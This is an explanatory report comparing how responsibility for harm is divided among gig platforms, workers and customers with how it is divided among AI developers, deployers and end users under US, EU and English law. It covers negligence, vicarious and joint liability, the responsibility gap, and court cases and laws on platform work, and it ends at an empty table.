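# Who answers for harm when a platform or an AI developer stands in the middle

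## Gig work, AI supplied through an API, and the law of responsibility

A gig platform, such as Uber, is a company whose app matches customers with workers who do short, separately paid jobs such as driving, delivering meals or cleaning. Platforms commonly set prices, decide which worker sees which job and remove workers who displease them. Yet their contracts usually describe the workers as independent contractors, so when somebody gets hurt, the company can argue that the worker is responsible. Courts and legislatures have argued over this arrangement for more than a decade.

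A similar chain has formed in artificial intelligence. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ("frontier") models. Many other businesses build products on those models without holding a copy. They use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model running on another company's servers. If the product harms someone, the business that sells it can blame the model, and the company that trained the model can blame the way the business used it. Whether responsibility weakens along this chain as it did in gig work is an open question in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

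### A ride across town and a question to a bank

A passenger who books a ride through an app has agreed to the platform's terms of use, and the driver has agreed to a separate set. Under the usual American contracts, the platform supplies software, and the driver, in business for himself, supplies the transport. In practice, though, both control the work. The driver operates the car, picks his hours and may decline a job. The platform decides which requests reach him, sets the fare, tracks the trip and can close his account. If the driver runs a red light, he, the passenger and a pedestrian may all be injured. The pedestrian is a third party, meaning someone harmed who has no contract with anyone in the chain.

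Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on her bank's website whether she can pay off her mortgage early without a charge, and it answers that she can. She repays, and the bank takes the £4,000 early-repayment charge set out in her mortgage agreement.

Another company, the developer, trained the model behind the bank's chatbot. The bank, which built the model into a service and offers it to the public, is the deployer, and the customer is the end user. Her only contract is with the bank, on terms that the deployer has set, as Norhashim notes in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report on a discussion among companies, officials and academics in Singapore. The developer has a contract with the bank, or with a cloud company that resells access. A third party can also lose money. Suppose the customer was selling the house and the sale collapses when she discovers the charge. The buyer loses the money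 already spent on a survey and has no contract with the bank or the developer.

Names for these roles vary. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call a bank in this position the "user" and reserve "deployer" for firms that adapt a model before it reaches the bank. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of an AI system is its "provider" and the organisation that uses the system is its "deployer".

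Control over the chatbot's answer is also split. The bank chose to let a chatbot handle mortgage questions, wrote its standing instructions, picked the documents it can draw on, and could have had a person check any statement about charges. The developer chose the training data, trained and tested the model, and decides when a new version replaces it. The customer chooses how to word her question and whether to rely on the reply.

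When she presses "send", the bank's software combines her question with its standing instructions and any documents it has looked up, and sends everything through the API to servers that the developer or its cloud partner normally controls. The model produces the reply there, and the bank's software passes it back to her screen. The developer is upstream in the contracts but also takes part in every exchange, and in this sense it stands between the deployer and the end user. A company that makes brakes for a carmaker is also upstream, but it has no part in any particular stop once the car has left the factory. The AI developer can technically filter requests, change the model for many deployers at once or cut one of them off, though the API terms affect how much of the traffic it may look at or keep. If a bank instead downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy,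 and runs it on its own machines, the developer has no part in the exchanges.

A business that deploys an AI model may not know all the risks. Reed and colleagues observe that developers understand their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how each business will use them, while the business knows its own use but may not know those limitations. Some risks arise from the combination of model and use, and appear only once the system is running. Even when the business learns of a risk, it may be unable to act on it. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warned that some companies that serve customers directly, perhaps small ones, would lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk.

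### The legal terms

Contract law enforces promises between the people who made them, so the bank's customer may have a claim against the bank but has little recourse against the developer. Tort law covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract, so the pedestrian's claim against the driver is a tort claim.

The most important tort here is negligence, or carelessness that causes harm. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the law firm Burges Salmon lists its elements: the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. Whether a claim succeeds also depends heavily on the kind of harm. A pedestrian with a broken leg has a routine claim against a careless driver. The disappointed house buyer has lost only money, so he would probably recover nothing from anyone in the AI chain. English courts generally allow negligence claims for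 purely financial loss only where the two sides had a special relationship, for instance because one took on responsibility for advising the other.

Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, and much of the law on defective products works this way, at least in part. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, defend it for harms with many contributors. They argue that if liability falls on those best placed to prevent the harm, they have a reason to take great care, and the victim no longer bears the loss as bad luck.

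Vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong because of one's relationship to that person. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule does not ordinarily extend to independent contractors, so a gig platform's liability for a driver's carelessness often depends on whether the driver is an employee or a contractor.

Joint and several liability matters when more than one party is at fault. Suppose a court values a victim's loss at £100,000 and finds the deployer 80 per cent responsible and the developer 20 per cent. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the full £100,000 from either party, and whichever pays can then claim the other's share, which is known as contribution. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer bears the whole loss. If each party owed only its own share, the victim would recover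 only £20,000 from the developer. English law generally applies joint and several liability where two or more wrongdoers cause the same damage, while the rules in American states vary.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement applying concepts like these to AI. The statement does not bind courts, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* The taskforce expects contract and negligence to govern most AI harm. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), it also concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and commits no wrong of its own. A company can still be vicariously liable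 for an employee who misuses an AI system.

A platform can try to avoid vicarious liability by arguing that its driver is a contractor, and a bank avoids it because its chatbot is not a person. But in the taskforce's view, as reported by Legal IT Insider, a business cannot avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information. According to Burges Salmon's summary, careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for the harm they cause, while the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. On this reading of English law, most claims lead to the deployer, which serves the victim well as long as the deployer can pay.

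### Blame, accountability and liability

"Responsibility" can mean at least three things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

Moral responsibility concerns blame. *Designing Responsibility*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), sets out the standard test, under which a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her act or omission was a cause of it and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. A bank manager who launched a chatbot knowing that it invented repayment terms would meet this test.

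Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a journalist. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. On this definition, a developer that publishes its own safety tests is transparent but not yet accountable.

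Legal liability here means the duty to compensate. Cooper and colleagues distinguish it from accountability, which means stepping forward to answer for harm. Either can occur without the other. A company can settle a lawsuit in full without ever explaining what went wrong, and a regulator can question and fine a bank without the customer receiving any money.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

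Two ideas from philosophy and political theory explain how responsibility might go missing.

So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the "problem of many hands". The usual responses were to rely on the official hierarchy or to hold everyone responsible together. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to examine each person's contribution and be strict about excuses.

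In his later chapter, Thompson answers two excuses. The first is that somebody else would have done it anyway. A developer could say this about supplying the bank, since a competitor would have sold it a similar model. Thompson replies that if this excuses one party, it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. The second excuse is ignorance. An executive is at fault if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if she did not foresee the particular blunder.

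Thompson concedes that this goes only so far. After a great organisational disaster, even the sum of everyone's individual faults can look small beside the harm. His remedy is to appoint people in advance, with enough knowledge and independence to oversee the organisation's structure and correct it, so that someone can be blamed if they do not. He admits the irony that this adds more hands, though with more precisely defined duties. Sometimes, too, it is not so hard to tell who did what. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. That choice was political and does not show that such a list would have been impossible to draw up.

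The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996, and a 2022 paper she wrote with Cooper and others restates her four barriers to accountability. One is many hands. Another is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable, so that no error counts as anybody's fault. A third is blaming the computer, which cannot bear blame. The fourth, and the most familiar from gig work, is what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability, in which software companies claim strong ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them in their terms of service.

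According to the 2022 paper by Cooper and colleagues, machine learning makes several of these problems worse. Many people have a hand in a model that one company trains and another adapts, and many more work on the product that contains it. Makers can also use statistical error as an excuse. If a system that detects tumours is 94 per cent accurate, as promised, they can describe each missed tumour as expected performance. Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through such a chain as a technical challenge that people can meet, not as a limit on what anyone could know.

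The other, more pessimistic idea comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that nobody is responsible for what they cannot control. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias then imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The building's operator did nothing wrong. The manufacturer can argue that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and that a machine which learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. The responsibility gap arises because nobody had enough control over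 the lift to answer for what it did.

In the problem of many hands, several people are each partly at fault, whereas in Matthias's gap there may be no one at fault. Suppose the bank told its chatbot never to express doubt, the developer knew that the model invented figures when documents were missing, and a contractor had loaded an out-of-date list of charges. This is a problem of many hands. If all three had taken reasonable care and the model had still produced a false sentence, the case would fall into Matthias's gap.

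The English law principle of material contribution applies where several parties each breached a duty and together caused a single harm, and no one contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. A claimant may then succeed by showing that a party's breach contributed materially to the harm. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce saw no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. The principle may help the customer in the careless version of the bank case, but in the careful version there is no breach, so she would need strict liability or a claim in contract.

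How often the careful version occurs is disputed. Matthias's strongest examples keep learning while in use, whereas a model behind an API normally has fixed parameters until the developer replaces it, so the developer can test the same version that customers will use. The developer still cannot predict everything the model will do from those parameters, a point Matthias also made about neural networks. Thompson's answer to the plea of ignorance applies here, because a developer or a bank that knows chatbots sometimes invent terms cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not foresee a particular invention. Matthias anticipated a similar argument and replied that a statistical fact about a machine does not guarantee against its errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. He may be right about moral blame for a single error, but liability is different because a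 company that knows roughly how often its product fails can set prices to cover the failures, insure against them or decide not to sell.

### The two questions

Responsibility is diffused when several parties contribute to an outcome and each can plausibly blame another. This is common and need not hurt the victim. If a bank refunds a customer who lost £4,000 through an error, the customer has no reason to care whose error it was. A liability gap is worse because no party that could have prevented the harm can in practice be made to pay. The deployer may be bankrupt, the developer may be out of legal reach, or the evidence may be on servers that the victim cannot access.

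The first question is whether responsibility erodes when a business builds on a developer's model through an API, as it does on gig platforms, and if so, whether the cause is the contracts, the division of control, the lack of information, the legal doctrine or the money. The second is which liability rules would close which part of the gap.

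## How gig platforms keep control while disclaiming responsibility

### The fissured workplace

Large companies were separating control of work from employment long before ride-hailing apps existed. David Weil, an economist who ran the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division from 2014 to 2017, calls the result the "fissured workplace". In *Preparing for the Future of Work Through Understanding the Present of Work*, Weil (2019) traced it to pressure from investors, which led companies to keep their most profitable activities and outsource the rest. They outsourced payroll and accounting first, then cleaning and security, and in some cases work as central as hotel housekeeping. The cleaning company that wins the hotel's contract may then hire a smaller firm to staff particular shifts. Every firm in the chain needs a profit, so margins are thinnest at the bottom, where wages are one of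 the few costs left to cut.

Weil argues that accidents become more likely when several companies share a job and nobody knows which of them is responsible for safety. In the mid-2000s, AT&T and Verizon relied on layers of subcontractors to extend their mobile networks, and workers on phone masts died at three times the rate of underground coal miners. Climbing masts is dangerous under any employer, so the figure does not show how many deaths the subcontracting caused.

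He describes many platforms, including Uber and the cleaning app Handy, as "digital fissured workplaces". The company promises customers a branded service of a certain standard, usually at a price it sets, and uses software to hold workers to that standard.

### How the arrangement works

Without a platform, a customer and a self-employed driver would agree a price and conditions between themselves. The platform replaces that bargain with standard terms for each of them, which neither can negotiate. Uber calls its product a "digital marketplace platform" in its *U.S. Terms of Use*. Prassl and Risak's *Uber, TaskRabbit, & Co* quotes an earlier American version that required passengers to acknowledge, in capital letters, that Uber did not provide transport.

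The terms then classify the worker. In Portugal, where Uber deals with small fleet businesses as well as drivers, its *TVDE Partner Terms* rule out an employment relationship with either the business or the drivers it uses. A court can disregard such clauses if it finds that the working relationship is different in practice, but the worker bears the burden of challenging them. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026), companies in many countries avoid obligations by treating workers as contractors, including those on minimum wages, workplace safety and social security. The classification may also decide whether an injured pedestrian can hold the platform vicariously liable.

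Platforms control fares, jobs and accounts largely through software, a practice known as algorithmic management, and use customers' ratings to judge the work. In the mid-2010s, according to Prassl and Risak, Uber drivers had to accept about 80 per cent of requests, usually without knowing the destination, and could lose their accounts if their average rating fell below 4.6 out of 5. Uber's more recent policy, which Lee and Chen quote in *Governing Global Gig Platforms in the Age of AI*, allows it to withdraw access from drivers whose ratings fall below the minimum for their city. Although customers give the ratings, Uber sets the minimum and decides what happens to drivers who fall below it. Tan, Aggarwal and colleagues point out in *The ethical debate about the gig economy* that workers also adjust their behaviour during the job to avoid a bad rating.

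This kind of supervision can penalise workers for things they did not do. Women who drive motorcycle taxis in Indonesia told researchers that some male passengers cancelled when they found out the driver was a woman. The cancellation then counted against the driver's performance score. One driver said that she and her colleagues asked such passengers to select "the driver is too far away" as the reason, because it did the drivers the least damage.

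The platform also knows more than the people on either side of it. *Taming Platform Power* (Rahman, Karunakaran and Cameron) attributes this to the platform's central position, since all the transactions and data pass through it. Uber, for example, stopped showing British drivers what passengers had paid when it introduced a new pricing system in 2023, and it forbids drivers to ask. The paper adds that a company that calls itself an intermediary can claim to be a mere conduit and avoid its industry's rules.

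American platforms commonly require customers and workers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. Their terms usually also bar people from combining their claims. A driver who believes the company underpaid him by two dollars a trip has little reason to bring a case alone, and because arbitration is usually private, other drivers may never learn the result. A pedestrian who has never accepted the terms can normally still go to court.

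### Agent or principal

A company that stands between a customer and a worker can still owe the customer the service. If a builder agrees to renovate a kitchen and hires an electrician, the builder is responsible to the homeowner for faulty wiring. The builder is the principal in the contract with the homeowner, meaning the party that makes the promise. An agent arranges a contract between two other people and is normally not a party to it.

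The UK Supreme Court has noted that British private hire operators, which take advance bookings for minicabs, have long used both designs. Uber's British rider terms of June 2016, set out in the judgment *Uber BV & Ors v Aslam & Ors* (2018), followed the agency design. Under these terms, Uber accepted the booking as the driver's "disclosed agent", which created a contract between the passenger and the driver for the journey. Gett's *Business User Terms* similarly allow Gett to process the booking and the payment without being a party to the transport contract.

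Suppose a driver brakes too late and his passenger breaks her wrist. Under the agency design, the driver promised the journey, so her contract claim is against him. To get compensation from the platform, she has to show that it was careless itself, perhaps because it ignored earlier complaints about him, or persuade a court to hold it liable for his carelessness. Under the principal design, the platform promised the journey. English law adds a duty of reasonable care to a consumer's contract for services, and the platform still owes that duty when someone else does the driving. She can claim from the platform, which can then try to recover the money from the driver.

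The principal design leaves two problems unsolved. A pedestrian still has no contract with the platform, and the platform can promise the journey to the passenger while treating the driver as self-employed.

After a High Court ruling in December 2021, Uber told London drivers in its *Driver Terms FAQ* that it would stop acting as an agent on 14 March 2022 and provide the transport itself. Its *Rider Terms FAQ* explained that passengers and drivers would each contract with Uber instead of with each other. Transport for London, the city's regulator, called in its *PHV Operator Contracts Guidance* (2022) for contracts that made the operator responsible for the journey as well as the booking.

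In January 2026 Uber switched to the agency design outside London. The trade magazine PHTM reported that new terms made drivers the suppliers of transport and Uber their booking agent. The reason appears to have been tax. In *Black cabs backed with fairer tax system* (2026), the British government said it was closing a scheme that had let a few large operators pay value added tax only on their profit margin, typically at an effective rate of 4 per cent. As an agent, Uber adds the tax only to its commission. According to Eastern Eye's *Uber avoids millions taxi tax outside London*, trips in London stayed under the old design and became subject to the full 20 per cent.

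Uber therefore promises passengers the journey in London, while in Manchester the driver makes that promise through an arrangement by Uber. Uber's UK general manager, Andrew Brem, told TaxiPoint that the change brought the company into line with the rest of the industry and did not fundamentally change how it operates. If he is right, Uber gave up a contractual responsibility to passengers without giving up much control.

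### Asking who acts as the employer

Prassl and Risak proposed a way to assign responsibility that depends less on how the platform words its contracts. Courts usually decide whether a worker is an employee by examining one contract at a time. The worker's contract with a customer may last only minutes, so it is unlikely to count as employment, and the platform says it is only a broker. A court may therefore find no employer, even though the worker spends all week under the platform's direction.

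Their "functional concept of the employer" starts with five functions that employers perform. It defines the employer as whoever plays a decisive role in performing them, whether one company or several. Each legal duty then falls on the party that performs the related function. The table applies the five functions to Uber and to TaskRabbit, an app for household jobs, as they operated in the mid-2010s.

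| Employer's function | Uber | TaskRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting and ending the relationship | Uber vetted drivers and could close their accounts. | TaskRabbit vetted workers and could remove them. |
| Receiving the work and its proceeds | Uber collected the fare. | TaskRabbit invoiced the customer, though some business clients took workers on for longer periods, much as they would agency staff. |
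| Providing work and pay | Uber supplied the requests and paid drivers after taking its commission. | TaskRabbit matched the parties and passed on the pay, but workers often set their own rates. |
| Directing the work | Uber controlled routes, vehicle standards and ratings. | TaskRabbit, the customer and the worker shared this function. |
| Running the business in the market | Uber set prices and controlled the brand. | The parties shared this function, and some workers brought their own tools or built up their own clientele. |

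Prassl and Risak conclude that Uber performed all five employer functions and was simply the drivers' employer. For TaskRabbit, who counts as the employer depends on the duty. They imagine a cleaner whose hourly rate is set by the platform. His first flat is so large that he cannot finish in the planned time, and his earnings fall below the minimum wage. The platform should make up the difference, because it determined his pay. If the customer insists that he use harsh chemicals, she should answer for the danger to his health, because she controlled how he did the work.

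A worker can perform some of the functions too. In another of their examples, a sought-after programmer sets her own high rates, so nobody else owes her a minimum wage if a job overruns. But if the platform's rating system consistently marks down women's work, the platform should answer for the discrimination, because it alone runs the ratings.

The approach makes it harder for a company to escape a duty by rewriting its terms, without treating every customer or platform as a full employer. But it would produce disputes over who played the "decisive role" when control is shared. It is mainly a theory of what businesses owe to workers, so an injured passenger would need another rule making whoever controls the work pay for harm to outsiders.

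### Effects on workers and customers

The most detailed recent evidence on pay comes from Britain. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with a group that helps gig workers get their personal data from platforms. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024, comparing the periods before and after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in 2023. Uber used to take a fixed percentage of the fare, but under dynamic pricing the fare and the driver's pay vary independently.

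Hourly pay depends heavily on whether waiting counts as work. From 2020 to 2024 the drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour if only the time from accepting a job to finishing it is counted, as Uber does. They earned £15.98 if all the time they were logged in and available is counted, as an employment tribunal did. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and the cost of the car. In the year after dynamic pricing began, average hourly pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 on the tribunal's measure, after adjustment for inflation, and from £37.01 to £35.91 on Uber's. Of 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

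Uber has said that its share of fares remained stable, and in the study the average driver's share was still 75 per cent. But the median was 71 per cent, and Uber took a larger percentage of expensive fares. If a driver receives £9 of a £10 fare and £30 of a £50 fare, for example, his average share is 75 per cent, but he has received only £39 of the £60 that passengers paid, or 65 per cent. Binns and colleagues calculated that Uber's revenue per driver-hour on trips, after paying the driver, rose from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after the change.

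The drivers in the study volunteered their data, and those with grievances may have been more likely to do so. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed during these years, so the comparison cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber called some of the claims "totally false" and said that drivers see what they could earn from a trip before they accept it. That answers part of the complaint about secrecy, but drivers still cannot see the passenger's fare or work out Uber's cut of that trip.

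American figures support the same conclusion but rest on a weaker sample. For Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), researchers interviewed 95 platform workers around the country and surveyed 127 in Texas. The organisation acknowledged in its *Testimony Before the Alaska House Committee on Labor and Commerce* (2026) that the survey was not representative. Human Rights Watch's *US Major Companies Violate Gig Workers Rights* (2025) reported that respondents received an average of $16.90 an hour including tips. They spent nearly half of it on work expenses. Human Rights Watch's *Platform Economy Runs Inequality and Sidesteps Labor Rights* (2025) puts the median at $5.12 an hour after subtracting both expenses and the value of benefits that employers typically provide, so workers took home more than that in cash.

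Losing an account can end a worker's income overnight. Simet (2025), one of the report's researchers, wrote that 40 of the 127 Texans had lost access to a platform at some point, and that half of them were later cleared of wrongdoing. An injury can also end a worker's income. Graeme Franes, a bicycle courier in Scotland, told Human Rights Watch that an attack broke his arm and left him unable to work for six months, during which he relied on friends and family.

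Evidence about harm to customers is less direct. Tim Sharp of the Trades Union Congress, a federation of British unions that campaigns against dynamic pay, collected accounts from 11 platform workers. In Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay*, a London driver called Khurram says he now works 12 hours a day instead of 10, sleeps at least two hours less and makes more mistakes on the road. Such accounts make a risk to passengers plausible but cannot show how many crashes it causes. Weil cites some statistical evidence from an older form of outsourcing. Hospitals that outsourced their cleaning had more infections, so splitting up the work can harm people outside the employment relationship.

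None of these studies measures whether injured customers get paid. Few people on the incomes described above could pay for a customer's serious injury themselves, so much depends on insurance. Many American states require cover for ride-hailing trips. A platform can also arrange cover while denying responsibility for the work. In the mid-2010s, TaskRabbit's terms disclaimed control over how workers performed their tasks, but its insurance scheme covered theft, property damage and bodily injury.

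### Flexibility, choice and price

Platforms defend the arrangement mainly by saying that workers want it. GPA's *Uber drivers' earnings cut after changes to 'dynamic pricing' algorithm* quotes an Uber statement that thousands of drivers make "the positive choice" to work with it. Many people do benefit. Prassl and Risak, though critical of the platforms, accept that workers can fit jobs around childcare and that online work can open the labour market to people excluded by disability.

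van Doorn (2024), in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, reached a mixed verdict after five years of research on food delivery and domestic cleaning in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York. Platform work helped people to manage some risks, including those that came with being a migrant, a tenant or a debtor, and exposed them to others, such as accidents and unstable pay. The more a worker depended on the income, the more the platform tended to become a source of risk. A student who delivers meals twice a week can turn down a bad offer more easily than someone whose rent depends on it. Mehmet, a London driver in Sharp's collection, said that he was free to choose his hours in theory but earned nothing unless he worked when the market demanded it.

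Platforms can also offer flexible hours while tightly controlling other parts of the work. Van Doorn draws on the sociologists Steven Vallas and Juliet Schor, who argue that platforms leave scheduling to workers and much of the evaluation to customers, but keep control of pricing, data and the allocation of jobs. A driver's freedom to choose his hours does not explain why the company should hide the fare from him, or why a passenger hurt during a ride should have to claim from him alone.

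Prassl and Risak acknowledge that platforms have offered customers cut-price services. Drivers' unpaid waiting probably helps passengers too, since Uber can keep more cars available at no extra cost and passengers find one sooner. But Binns and colleagues found that British passengers paid more after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. That comparison covers only Uber's prices over time, so it does not show whether its rides were still cheaper than a taxi.

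Lyft promised drivers that they would keep at least 70 per cent of weekly earnings, and *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) examines the promise as a possible alternative to minimum-pay rules like New York's. A guaranteed percentage limits the company's cut but does not guarantee an hourly wage, because a driver who waits an hour for a request earns nothing in that hour.

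### The five parts of the mechanism

The arrangement combines five parts, which can also occur separately:

- Interposed contract: the company replaces a direct bargain between customer and worker with its own terms for each.
- Retained control: it keeps the power to set prices, allocate work, enforce standards and cut people off.
- Disclaimed relationship: it denies that it employs the worker, that it provides the service, or both.
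- Withheld information: it sees both sides of the transaction and decides how much each may know.
- A party unable to pay: the person left with the legal responsibility lacks the money or insurance to cover the harm.

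## How courts and legislatures have made platforms answerable

Courts and legislatures have challenged this arrangement with different kinds of rules. Some let a judge disregard the platform's description of its relationship with the worker. Others presume that the worker is an employee until the platform proves otherwise. An injured passenger needs a different kind of rule, usually one that makes the company pay whatever the driver's employment status. Most of the recent American cases against Uber depend on this last kind.

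### Looking past the contract

Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar drove for Uber in London and claimed the minimum wage and paid holiday. British law gives these rights to "workers", a class between employees and the fully self-employed that covers people who personally do work for someone else's business. Uber replied that the drivers worked for their passengers. Under its written terms, the contract for each journey was between driver and passenger, and Uber argued that a court had to start from those terms.

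In *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the drivers. Lord Leggatt reasoned that Parliament had created the rights the drivers claimed, so the question was whether the drivers fitted the definition in the statute, whatever the contract called them. Parliament had stepped in because employers can usually dictate terms to the people who work for them. If a court began with those terms, the employer could decide for itself whether the law applied. The statutes also cancel any clause that aims to exclude their protection, and Lord Leggatt treated Uber's denial that it directed or controlled its drivers as such a clause.

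He then looked at who controlled the service. Uber set the fares and its own cut, and it wrote the terms for both sides. It hid the destination until the passenger was in the car, and it logged drivers out for ten minutes if they kept turning down trips. It also prevented drivers and passengers from exchanging contact details, so a driver could not build up his own customers. Ratings were especially strong evidence of control, because Uber used them only to manage drivers and decide whom to remove. Passengers could not use them to choose a driver, since the app sent the nearest one. In practice, a driver could increase his earnings only by working longer hours.

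The same test can favour a platform. A hotel booking site also has standard terms, collects payment, takes a commission and handles complaints, but the hotel sets its own price, decides what to offer and can deal directly with the guest next time. Lord Leggatt accepted that such a site is an agent and that the hotel runs an independent business.

Uber's case also had a simpler flaw. A company cannot become someone's agent just by telling a customer that it is. The drivers' only written agreements were with Uber's Dutch parent company, and nothing in them authorised the London company to make contracts for the drivers. The reasoning about the statute matters more, because better paperwork might have fixed this flaw but could not have fixed the first.

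Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy* records Uber's response that the decision concerned a small group of drivers who used the app in 2016, and that it had since changed its business, for instance by giving drivers full transparency about the price and destination of trips. A company can respond to a ruling like this by changing how it operates as well as its written terms, and drivers may then need a new case to find out whether the changes were enough. The company can also reverse such changes, as Uber did in 2023 when it decided to hide passengers' fares from British drivers.

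The ruling did not make Uber liable for its drivers' accidents. In a 2020 case about a doctor who examined job applicants for Barclays Bank, the Supreme Court had declined to tie vicarious liability to the statutory definition of a worker because the two serve different purposes. So even when Uber owes a driver holiday pay, a pedestrian he injures still has to prove that Uber is responsible for his driving.

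### Who promises the journey

Lord Leggatt also doubted whether a London minicab company could lawfully act only as an agent. Under a 1998 Act, only a licensed operator may accept a booking in London, and Uber's drivers did not hold operators' licences. If the drivers were the ones contracting with passengers, they were arguably accepting bookings illegally. Lord Leggatt left the point undecided, but the High Court settled it in December 2021. Its declaration, which the UK Supreme Court (2025) later quoted, requires a London operator "to enter as principal into a contractual obligation with the passenger".

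Uber then tried to get the same rule imposed on its competitors in the rest of England and Wales. It argued that the law should compel every operator to contract directly with passengers, as Uber did, which would make VAT payable on all their fares (Tax Adviser, *Private hire operators*). The High Court agreed, but two rivals, Delta and Veezu, persuaded the Court of Appeal to reverse the decision. The Supreme Court dismissed Uber's appeal in July 2025 (Gouriet and Feeney, *Private hire vehicles and contracting*). A different statute, from 1976, governs operators outside London. It does not require an operator who accepts a booking to contract as principal (FTB Chambers, *Supreme Court Dismisses Appeal in Uber Britannia Ltd v Sefton Borough Council*, 2025).

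Six months later, according to the trade press, Uber itself adopted the agency design outside London. Passengers there may have lost less than the new terms suggest. LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court* (2025) reports that section 56(1) of the 1976 Act deems the operator liable even if it did not contract as principal. If that liability extends to a crash caused by a careless driver, a passenger in Manchester is in much the same position as one in London. But the dispute was between minicab companies, with tax at stake, and involved no injured passenger.

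### Presuming employment

An employment tribunal heard Aslam and Farrar's claim in 2016, but it was not finally decided until 2021. A legal presumption makes such cases easier for claimants by putting the burden of proof on the company.

California's version is the "ABC test", which the state's Supreme Court adopted in 2018 and the legislature extended from January 2020. A worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

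- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction.
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: the worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Condition B is awkward for a ride-hailing company, which would have to show that driving passengers is not its usual business.

Uber, Lyft and other platforms responded with a ballot measure, Proposition 22, which voters approved in November 2020. It makes app-based drivers independent contractors if the company leaves them free to choose their hours, decline requests and work for competitors. In return, drivers get some benefits, including accident insurance and guaranteed earnings of 120 per cent of the minimum wage. The guarantee covers only the time from accepting a request to completing it, so drivers are still unpaid while they wait between requests. The California Supreme Court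 upheld the measure in 2024.

The ABC test therefore applied to ride-hailing for less than a year, but violating it could still be expensive. California sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020 for misclassifying drivers. According to Law360's *Lyft To Pay $272.5M To Settle California Misclassification Suit*, Lyft agreed in October 2026 to pay $272.5 million, which state officials called the largest settlement of its kind in California's history.

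The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers a much larger area. If a platform controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of them as self-employed. The definition of employment still comes largely from national law, so the same delivery app could be an employer in one country and not in another.

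The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) also requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and it allows only a human to decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Its rules on personal data in algorithmic management cover self-employed people as well, so a courier who fails to establish employment still has those protections. Some regulators were already acting under existing law. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

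A presumption of employment does not help much if the worker already has an employer with no money. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) examine subcontracting in German food delivery, where other companies employ the riders who deliver for a platform. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support a ban on subcontracted labour. The directive is less strict. It requires governments to give people who work through intermediaries the same protection as those hired directly, and mentions joint and several liability as one way to do this. Under such liability, a rider could claim unpaid wages from the platform if the subcontractor failed to pay them.

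EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that 23 of the 27 missed the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, named the four that met it.

| Position at the deadline | Countries |
|---|---|
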